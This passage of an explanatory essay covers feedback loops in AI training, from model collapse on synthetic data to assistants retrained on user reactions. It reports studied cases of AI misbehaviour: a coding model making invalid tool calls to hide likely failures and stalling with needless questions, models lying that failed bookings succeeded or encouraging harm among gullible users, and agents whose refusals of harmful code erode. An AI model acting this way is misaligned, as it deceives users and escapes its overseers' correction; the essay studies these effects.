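Every model got worse when synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, but not when they were added to it. Each model made one pass through its data, so models with larger accumulated datasets also trained for longer, and their improvement does not show that they learned anything from the synthetic stories. In a test with a fifth of the stories, four accumulated batches lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, but three passes through the real stories alone lowered it to 1.99.

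Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces. The error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses became rarer in the generated images, although the model could reproduce them when given a photograph that contained them.

The low-temperature results show how much faster a loop degrades when every generation errs in the same direction. The bound of 1.64c depends on the errors being random. Suppose that each synthetic batch also shifts the estimate by a fixed amount δ. Under accumulation the shifts add up to

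δ(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

This sum grows without limit, so accumulating data slows the growth of a systematic error but does not stop it. After 100 generations the sum is about 4δ, compared with 99δ under replacement.

### How much real data is enough

Anchor data can stop such an error from growing indefinitely, because they pull every generation back towards the same place. If a tenth of each generation's data is real and the rest comes from the latest model, the loop gain falls to 0.9 and the total shift settles at 9δ.

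Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, derive a general condition for this kind of loop. Each model trains on a fixed real dataset together with samples from its predecessor, and λ is the weight of the synthetic data relative to the real data. Let g be the distance between the real data and the best model that training could produce from them, γ the curvature of the loss near that model, and K a limit on how much the curvature varies between cases. Retraining is stable if

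λ(1 + Kg/γ) < ½

Like the contraction condition, εβ/γ < 1, this condition is easier to satisfy with more curvature. But the contraction theorem guarantees convergence from any starting model, whereas this result requires the first model to be close to the best one. The same real data can be reused in every round.

If the best model is perfect, g is zero and the condition requires λ to be below ½, so synthetic data must make up less than a third of the total. This is stricter than necessary, because near a perfect model the loop gain is λ/(1 + λ), the synthetic share of the data, which is always below 1. Lee and Zrnic's formula for anchor data gives the same result if the original factor is 1. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the theorem assumes each model starts from its predecessor's parameters, and they know of no leading model trained that way.

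A very small amount of real data can prevent total collapse. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports research suggesting that a single data point from the outside world could be enough. In the normal-distribution example, replacing one of the 100 synthetic samples with a fresh real one in each generation stops the expected variance from falling to zero, but the variance settles at only about two thirds of its original value. With ten real samples, it settles at 95 per cent.

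### Sampling a bias or magnifying it

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied how a dataset's bias changes when a model's outputs become later training data. They found that the bias grows less if the outputs behave like samples from the training distribution, a property they call consistent calibration. Their experiments covered image classification, labelling people's roles in pictures, and text generation.

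Suppose a dataset contains blurred pictures of people cooking, and 70 per cent of the labels are "woman". A model that cannot tell the person's gender from the picture could label each new picture "woman" with 70 per cent probability, which on average leaves the share unchanged. If it always gives the more likely label, all the new labels are "woman". Adding one such batch per round, each as large as the original dataset, raises the share to 85, 90 and then 92.5 per cent.

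Sampling labels according to their probabilities makes individual labels less accurate than always choosing the likelier one. If 70 per cent of the people are women, labelling everyone a woman is right 70 per cent of the time, while assigning that label at random to 70 per cent of them is right only 58 per cent of the time. An organisation that judges its model by accuracy alone would therefore always choose the likelier label, which magnifies the bias.

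Temperature has a similar effect on text. If a model chooses between two phrasings and x is the probability of one of them, sampling at temperature τ changes that probability to

q(x) = x^(1/τ) / [x^(1/τ) + (1 − x)^(1/τ)]

The slope of this curve at an even split is 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1 the curve is the diagonal, as in Pólya's urn. At 0.3 the slope is 3.3, so an even split is unstable and one phrasing takes over, as one area came to receive nearly all the patrols when police went to the top-ranked squares. At temperatures above 1 the shares move towards an even split, which also distorts the data unless the two phrasings were equally common at the start.

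### Filtering as a form of training

People rarely publish everything a model produces. Someone who generates four pictures may post the best and delete the rest, so the next model trains only on the pictures people chose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) shows that retraining on outputs selected in this way optimises the preference behind the selection, even though nobody gives the model a reward. Variety falls as the preferred outputs become more common.

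Suppose a model draws in two styles, and users who see one picture in each style choose style A 60 per cent of the time. They see random pairs and post their favourite from each. If x is the share of style A in the model's output, its share of the next training set is

x² + 2x(1 − x) × 0.6

If the two styles start evenly split, style A's share rises to 55 per cent after one round, 74 per cent after five and 89 per cent after ten. A mild preference for style A eventually eliminates the other style, even though the other would still be chosen over A 40 per cent of the time.

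The effect is stronger when users choose from many candidates. If the chance of picking an output x is proportional to e^r(x), where r is its appeal, then after t rounds

share of x ∝ original share × e^(t·r(x))

Style A would now have a 98 per cent share after ten rounds. Training a model to maximise r, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, leads to a distribution of the same form. The number of rounds corresponds to one divided by the strength of the penalty, so each further round of filtering has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

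Real data limit the effect. With random pairs, style A settles at 79 per cent if real pictures, split evenly between styles, make up a tenth of each training set, and at 55 per cent if they make up half. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports similar behaviour in an image model trained on ten classes of picture. Aeroplanes, the preferred class, became increasingly common, and adding real images counteracted this. However, a limited amount of real data did not protect the model when an attacker manipulated the selection.

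These models keep users' preferences fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change in response to the model's output, as users' tastes do with a recommender. The risks then include drifting preferences as well as a loss of variety. In the paper, a developer can steer where the loop settles by choosing the content of the real data and their share of the training data.

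### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Three define it as a rise in error on real data, whether any rise, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution, and define collapse as vanishing variance, lost rare cases, merged categories or invented data. The last concerns how much a model gains from additional data.

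Researchers can therefore disagree about the same result. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. The experiment by Shumailov and colleagues is also ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues note that its error levelled off, but later models generated text that the first model would never have produced.

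Schaeffer and colleagues give most weight to studies with realistic conditions. They expect no catastrophic rise in error, because developers keep old data, collect more and filter it better. They do expect models to lose some rare cases, but cannot say how many or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so their forecast is not an independent check on it. However, the forecast is consistent with the mathematical results, which show that accumulating data keeps the average error bounded but leaves rare items most at risk of being lost.

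### Many models and one web

Web text comes from many models, which can pass on knowledge as well as errors. Vu et al. (2026) found in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?* that models can learn concepts missing from their own original data, but can also become more alike on the tasks they share. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), whether a model collapses depends on where its data ultimately come from. A model trained entirely on synthetic text can remain stable if the model that generated the text learned only from stable sources.

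*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a 2026 study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that changes how models are trained. The study's method, truncated cross-entropy, gives less weight to words the model already predicts with great confidence, so training reinforces the most common patterns less. This delays collapse but does not remove its cause. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as high a proportion of synthetic data before they showed signs of collapse.

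Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in over a third of pages published since the release of ChatGPT, and in a tenth of all 10,000 pages Pew sampled in July 2026, regardless of age. The larger figure covers only pages with a detectable date, which Pew says are not a random subset of the web.

If a developer trained on such a sample without filtering it, λ would be about 0.11, well below the limit of ½ for a perfect model. For recent pages alone, it would be about 0.54, slightly above the limit. A model could exceed the limit without collapsing, because the condition is stricter than necessary. Pew also counts text that AI has substantially edited, so many of these pages may contain human work. People decide which AI text to publish, so the web is probably closer to the filtered loop than to a model trained on its own unfiltered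 output.

Pew's figures measure how much AI text is online, not how it affects the models trained on it. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* provides more direct evidence by measuring how varied the information in models' answers is. The study found that newer models gave more varied answers than older ones, though still less varied than web search results. Progressive collapse would have made the newer models' answers less varied, but developers changed much else between those models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of synthetic data.

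## Assistants that learn from their users

Text that a model writes today may take years to reach another model's training data, mixed with everything else on the web. The loop is much faster when an assistant learns directly from its users. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version of Composer, converts their reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs coding tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28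 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response time fell by 10.3 per cent.

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of its reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion is worth

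0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent when p is below 25 per cent. After training, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1 per cent, and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

A reward of zero for doing nothing can also cause trouble. Composer has to call tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any attempt with an invalid call. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a task has a 30 per cent chance of success. A proper attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while an attempt with an invalid call is removed from the data and earns 0. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This is selective recording in which the model influences which of its own failures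 are recorded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second, less obvious fault was that Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but Composer had no incentive to return to editing, and its editing rate fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users make such faults easier to find. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work are less likely to tolerate the cheating. Their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, which it did not do in either example. Cursor noticed the fall in editing because it was monitoring the editing rate separately from the reward. Users can also expose only the faults they notice. A programmer will soon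 tire of an assistant that keeps asking questions, but may accept code with a hidden security flaw.

### Who judges the lessons

A system that learns from its own work needs a judge, meaning whatever decides which attempts are good enough to learn from. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compared several judges over 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. In most of them, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It tried 30 requests a day, and a simulated user reacted to each result. Every night it trained on the attempts the judge had accepted, along with recent lessons from earlier nights. An exam on 50 separate requests scored it from 0 to 100.

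The table shows the first experiment, which had five lives for each judge, though one self-judging life crashed early. The model scored about 13 before any training.

| Judge | What the judge sees | Average score on day 14 | Standard deviation between lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 | 0.2 |
| User's stated verdict | Whether the user praised or complained, read without error | 42 | 23 |
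| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 | 12 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | The same, plus the user's reaction | 23 | 17 |
| No training | | 14 | 2 |

Lives in which the model judged itself did well at first, averaging 55 by day 7 against 62 for lives that learned from true outcomes, but they lost most of the gain in the following week. In five year-long lives where the model judged itself and also read the user's words, scores peaked at about 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, with three lives at zero. A year-long life that learned from true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 onwards.

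Between 17 and 47 per cent of the self-judged lessons were failed attempts, which may explain the decline. But among the self-judging lives, this share only weakly separated good lives from bad ones. With every judge except the true outcome, the model also got a second try after a rejected attempt and trained on the difference between the two tries. Kongsilp did not test the true-outcome judge with second tries, so they may explain part of the gap.

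The scores also measure a narrower skill than they appear to, because nearly all the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase. Before training, the model bought something on 19 per cent of exam tasks and usually ran into the 15-step limit. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something on 99 per cent, but the average quality of a purchase hardly changed, from 67 to 63 out of 100. In a life that "collapsed", the model had almost stopped buying, which is different from the model collapse seen in generative models.

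### Polite thanks for failed work

Kongsilp then tried a separate judge that read the user's request and reaction but never saw the result. The judge's weights stayed frozen, so the model could not change how it was judged. With users who reacted plainly, four of five lives reached scores between 34 and 59, although none learned from more than seven lessons in two weeks.

More realistic users, who were sometimes vague or polite about failures, caused more trouble. With the second version of the judge, two lives scored 55 and 57 on day 14, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one case the model had bought nothing, but the shopper said "thank you so much for trying to help me", and the judge gave the top score with 92 per cent confidence. The three collapsed lives had each learned from between one and three such failures on the first night.

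These mistakes may have done so much damage partly because the model trained on each step separately, which gives a failed attempt of 15 steps five times the weight of a three-step purchase. With these lengths, the share of successful steps in the training data exceeds the model's own success rate only if the judge accepts successes more than five times as often as failures. When Kongsilp gave each attempt equal weight and waited for five new lessons before training, two of five lives still collapsed, so weighting was not the only problem.

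A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misread 1 per cent of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 16 per cent for the second version. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes, while the fifth collapsed after learning from a single failure. By day 60 the four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10 per cent of their lessons were failures. They received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for lives that learned from true outcomes. Having so few lessons may be the cause, but the first version's lives had even fewer and held their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp proposes testing this by limiting a true-outcome life to two lessons a day.

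Across 97 two-week lives, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Without the true-outcome lives, it was −0.61. The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has stopped buying can produce only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since all lives start at about the same level. Of 20 lives with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below, compared with none of the other 13.

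In a second benchmark, the model handled customer service for airlines and shops, and customers could not see whether it had made the right changes in the database. They often sincerely thanked it for work it had done wrongly. The third judge interpreted the thanks correctly, yet 80 per cent of the lessons it accepted were failures. A model with 1.7 billion parameters went from completing 23 per cent of exam tasks to completing 4 per cent. Even when it learned from true outcomes, its score fell to 13 per cent, perhaps because about three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks. It improved on airline tasks but got much worse at telephone support, which it never practised.

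All these users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers himself. He also built the third judge after seeing the second one fail, and its instructions included an example almost identical to the reaction that had caused trouble, so its success with those shoppers is not an independent test. Real users may be more or less polite, and larger models may judge themselves better.

More dependable feedback avoids some of these problems. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), small models played two text games without being told the rules. The models wrote down what they had learned from each game, and training then built those lessons into their weights. They won more often with each round of training, without a numerical reward. But the games gave accurate feedback when a move hit a wall or ended in a hole, and the experiment covered only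 a few rounds.

### When users like the wrong thing

Users can also approve of an answer because it flatters them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model praised people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

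According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

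The update had also done well in OpenAI's offline tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. The A/B tests had the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on what users liked at the time. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over concerns about behaviour even if A/B results are good.

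The company withdrew the update within days, so the case shows the effect of one round of training on approval, not of a loop that grew over many rounds. In an earlier note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic answers increased people's trust in the AI, their preference for it and their dependence on it. If sycophancy has these effects, people who keep returning to a flattering assistant may appear satisfied for a long time.

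### Finding the users who are easiest to please

An average across users can also hide what happens to a minority of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a safety-tuned model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful urges, such as drug use, when acting as a therapist for users, some of whom rewarded that encouragement, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded when users could not see the error.

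The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The model learned to encourage harm among these users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Suppose encouraging harm gains one point with a gameable user and loses one with anyone else. A model that encouraged harm with everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per user. A model that could tell the two groups apart and encouraged harm only with gameable users would gain an average of 0.02 points per user, and ratings from the other 98 per cent would not penalise the behaviour because those users would never receive it.

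The simulated users' descriptions included hints that the gameable ones were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held without those hints, as long as something in the conversation distinguished the two groups. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 per cent gameable users, because these tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

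Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in ordinary safety data. Even when this made up three quarters of the training set, it did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model went from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. This subtler behaviour got past the filter and still earned good ratings.

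No real users took part, and some of the settings were deliberately artificial. The study shows that this kind of training can produce a model that finds and exploits a small group of users, but not how many real users would reward harmful advice. Cursor's users can often check whether code works, which gives them some protection that people seeking reassurance lack.

### Bias that passes through people

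The discussion so far has treated users' judgment as fixed while the model learns from it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people also pick up biases from an AI, in experiments with a total of 1,401 participants.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time. New participants then made their own judgment on each trial, saw the network's answer, and could change their minds. Their initial judgments became more biased, from 51 per cent "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61 per cent in the last.

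People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. The effect depended on both the answers and how the researchers labelled them. The figure rose only to 55 per cent when they described the network as another person, and to about the same level when they described human answers as coming from an AI.

The network amplified the bias fivefold, from 3 points to 15. The new participants, who had no bias just before they interacted with the network, absorbed about 40 per cent of its bias on average, or 75 per cent by the last block. Multiplying the two steps gives a rough loop gain of between 2 and 4, so the network's amplification more than offset the damping by people.

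How much the network contributed to the bias depended on how noisy its training data were. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced the bias exactly. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, because always giving the more common label was the most accurate strategy, as with Taori and Hashimoto's cooking pictures. With clean labels, the network's factor would be 1 and the loop gain would be below 1, so the bias would fade.

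The loop gain is only an extrapolation, because the experiment stopped after one round and nobody trained a second network on the answers of people the first had influenced. How much of an algorithm's bias people adopted also varied between tasks. In an experiment on the direction of moving dots, an algorithm with a bias of 25 points shifted people's estimates by only 2 points, or by 5 in a longer version.

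In the same dot task, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The accurate and biased algorithms had equal measured influence, but participants said the accurate one had influenced them more, and people are less likely to correct for an influence they do not notice.

Such a loop can also form within a single long conversation, without retraining. Dohnány and colleagues propose that chatbots' tendencies and users' cognitive biases can reinforce each other, strengthening harmful beliefs in vulnerable people. They call this "bidirectional belief amplification".

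### Could a whole population lock in a belief?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) extends the idea to everyone who uses the same assistant. In its model, one assistant and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user takes a new measurement with some random error, learns the assistant's belief, and combines the two. The assistant then combines all the users' beliefs.

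Each belief has a precision, which is one divided by its variance and sets how much weight it deserves. The assistant multiplies each user's precision by a trust factor λ₁, and each user multiplies the assistant's by λ₂. The users' mistake is to treat the assistant's belief as independent evidence when it already contains their own. If every user starts with one unit of precision, the assistant collects (N − 1)λ₁ units, and each user gets back

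(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units of evidence that the group already had. This is the loop gain. If it is below 1, each repetition of old evidence counts for less than the last, and new measurements eventually bring everyone to the truth. Above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a constant rate, so the earliest ones determine the belief for good. With 100 users, lock-in requires only that both trust factors exceed 0.1.

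That threshold is low because the assistant adds up the confidence of all its users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each individual less as a group grows. If the assistant averaged its users' beliefs instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the loop gain would be λ₂. Lock-in would then occur only if users trusted the assistant more than themselves, regardless of the number of users.

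A locked-in belief in this model can still be close to the truth. With 100 users whose errors are independent, its typical error is at most a tenth of the typical error of a single measurement. The users would be slightly wrong and far too confident. A large error would require something the model leaves out, such as a mistake that most users share from the start.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 language-model agents, which held opinions on topics such as population decline. An "authority", played by the same language model, read all their opinions and sent back a summary. The agents then updated their views without any new evidence about the topics. On all four topics, they converged towards one end of the scale. Averaging opinions would bring the agents together in the middle, so the shift to an extreme is probably partly due to how this language model summarises and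 responds to arguments.

The researchers analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. A further analysis of the most active users controlled for differences between them. All six estimates pointed to a loss of variety after the switches, but only two were statistically significant.

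Even a clear drop at those dates would not establish a loop, because a new version may answer differently for reasons unrelated to what it learned from users, and people may then ask it different things. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred, and call for randomised trials. Their results justify such trials but are not good evidence that lock-in is under way.

### Agents whose refusals erode

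An agent can change its behaviour by saving notes, creating tools or rearranging the steps of its work, even if nobody retrains the underlying model. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that such changes, as well as self-training, can make an agent less safe. The paper calls this "misevolution".

In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarising the strategies it had used. Before this, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. When given its own notes, it refused 54.4 per cent, and it produced working harmful code for 20.6 per cent of requests, up from 0.6 per cent. The comparison was with an agent that had no notes, so some of the effect might come from giving the model any long text about coding. Telling the agent to treat its notes as reference material raised refusals to 66.9 per cent.

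Self-training had a more gradual effect. Models that invented coding problems and learned from solving them became steadily less safe over 200 training steps, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.8 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

Another system changed its workflow to write three solutions to each problem and combine them. This helped with ordinary programming, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 36 to 6 per cent. The step that combined solutions tended to favour the most detailed one, which for a harmful request could be the most complete piece of malicious code.

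In these loops, what the agent keeps depends on its success at the task, and refusing harmful requests does not count towards success. Nothing corrects the refusal rate once it has changed, so small changes can build up, as sampling errors do when generative models train on their own output. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes the same risks and notes that a poorly designed memory can make them worse.

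The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds, testing it with ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began associating refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed. This was a single simulated run, but it resembles the shopping models that collapsed after one or two bad lessons. In both cases, the judge counted a pleased customer as a success.

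Memory can be useful when the feedback is reliable. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a banking agent a store of written rules and left its model unchanged. The agent could add a rule only after learning whether its work was correct, and after a failure it could record only what to avoid. This raised its success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times. But the agent attempted the same 97 tasks four times, so some of the gain came from remembering solutions to tasks it had already seen. The study did not test whether the agent's refusals changed.

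## When learned values decide what is learned next

The simulated customer-service agent that started granting refunds after one high rating had acquired a preference, which then affected what it experienced next. People's tastes can develop the same way. A child who enjoys a first piano lesson practises more, and practice makes the piano more fun to play. Better data can in principle correct a false belief about crime or credit risk, but if a loop changes what the learner wants, it is less clear what would count as an error.

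### Two instruments

A small model with invented numbers shows how such a preference can grow. A child owns a piano and a guitar. Let x be the value the child has learned to put on playing the piano minus the value of playing the guitar, so an indifferent child has x = 0. The child picks the piano with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βx)). The piano's share of the playing minus the guitar's is then tanh(βx/2), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The preference changes according to

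dx/dt = −λx + k·tanh(βx/2)

Here λ is the rate at which a preference fades if nothing renews it, k is how much playing an instrument adds to its appeal, and β is how strongly the child's choice depends on value. At β = 0 the child picks at random, and at a very high β the child nearly always picks the current favourite, even if the preference is slight. β corresponds to one over the temperature in a language model.

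Near x = 0, tanh(βx/2) is about βx/2, so the preference changes at a rate of about (kβ/2 − λ)x. Indifference is therefore stable only if kβ is below 2λ. A child who kept to a fixed mix of instruments would end up with a preference of k/λ times the difference in playing, and near x = 0 that difference is about βx/2, so the loop gain there is kβ/(2λ).

With λ = k = 0.1 per week, the threshold is β = 2. The table follows two children who both start with a slight preference for the piano.

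| Week | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x if β = 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| x if β = 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The child with β = 3 chooses the piano 54 per cent of the time at first and 93 per cent once x settles at about 0.86. A child starting with an equally slight preference for the guitar would settle at −0.86. The loop gain at both points is only 0.39, so a few good lessons on the other instrument would not change the preference for long. The two children in the table get the same enjoyment from practice and differ only in how consistently they follow their preferences.

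The model's largest omission is any reward that depends on what the instruments are really worth to the child. Suppose the piano is truly better by w, and experience corrects the preference at a rate c:

dx/dt = −λx + k·tanh(βx/2) + c(w − x)

With β = 3 and w = 0.2, a child whose initial preference for the guitar exceeds about 0.14 still ends up preferring the guitar, at x = −0.48, if c is 0.02. If c is 0.05 or more, every child ends up preferring the piano, but at c = 0.05 the child overrates the piano, with x at 0.47 instead of 0.2.

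Even this version is optimistic, because c would shrink as the preference grew and the child stopped trying the guitar. The model also leaves out good and bad days, which could decide which way the preference grows when it starts near zero. And it assumes that playing an instrument makes it more appealing. If the child gets bored instead, k is negative and the preference always returns to balance.

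### Steering and learning

A recommender can also predict clicks more accurately by steering, which here means making its users more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering to market power, since a platform can steer only as far as its predictions move people. If a company replaces model θ with model θ′, the fall in performative risk is the sum of two parts:

learning = loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ′ on D(θ)

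steering = loss of θ′ on D(θ) − loss of θ′ on D(θ′)

In the borrower example, moving from the stable point to the optimum loses 0.007 through learning and gains 0.011 through steering.

Repeated retraining treats the latest data as fixed, so it never picks a model for its effect on future data. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that a different training set-up can remove this protection even if the loss stays the same. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change that a system causes in its own data. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the collision it predicted. They call the incentive to cause a shift hidden if the shift would improve the system's performance but training does not lead the system to exploit it.

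They built two simple tests that make it easy to spot a system that responds to this incentive. In one, the system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for any single round is zero for both. Whenever its prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number is exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, always predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Predicting zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second lowers the average to about 1.25, because it adds about 0.25 to the error on the second number but eliminates the error on the first in the next round.

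In the other test, the system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a unit more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full unit. The researchers trained the system to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should always defect.

Learners given ordinary training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Learners in large populations often failed the tests. Those that had happened to cooperate earlier had higher scores at selection, so their behaviour spread even though no single learner was planning ahead.

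Some learners failed even when selection followed every round. The researchers suggest this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and therefore scores well. They found the same problem without a population of learners when they tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward from each action. If the previous move were random, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −0.5. But a learner that usually repeats its last move mostly sees defection earn −0.5 and cooperation earn 0. In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

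The remedy they tested, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so when one learner makes a sacrifice, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. This reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection after every round, up to a fifth of moves were still cooperative. Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had improved accuracy but also made users' interests, and the mix of users, change faster. Among models with the same accuracy, population-based training caused extra change only when accuracy was above 60 per cent.

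A company that runs A/B tests for weeks and keeps the version with the best final results applies a similar kind of selection. If each version keeps its own users, a version that makes its users easier to please will tend to win. Moving users between versions at random would be a form of context swapping, but the recommender result is a reason not to rely on it. Krueger and colleagues deliberately built environments that reward shifting the data, so their experiments do not indicate how often deployed systems shift theirs.

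### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Steering is more dangerous when a system learns its goal from the data. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. The paper's example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child will earn 10 units of reward if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

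A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function that it will learn on average. It is uninfluenceable if the agent's experience matters only as evidence about a world that already determines the right reward function R:

P(R | experience) = the sum, over possible worlds μ, of P(R | μ) × P(μ | experience)

Otherwise it is influenceable. The child's question can fall into any of three categories, depending on what the parents would say.

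| What the child knows | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child does not know on which career | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

If the parents agree on a career, the child learns a fact by asking either of them. If they disagree and the child knows what each would say, the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. In the middle case, each parent has the same 50% chance of saying "banker", so the child cannot change the probability of that answer by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents happen to disagree, that choice still determines the career, and there is no single right answer to discover.

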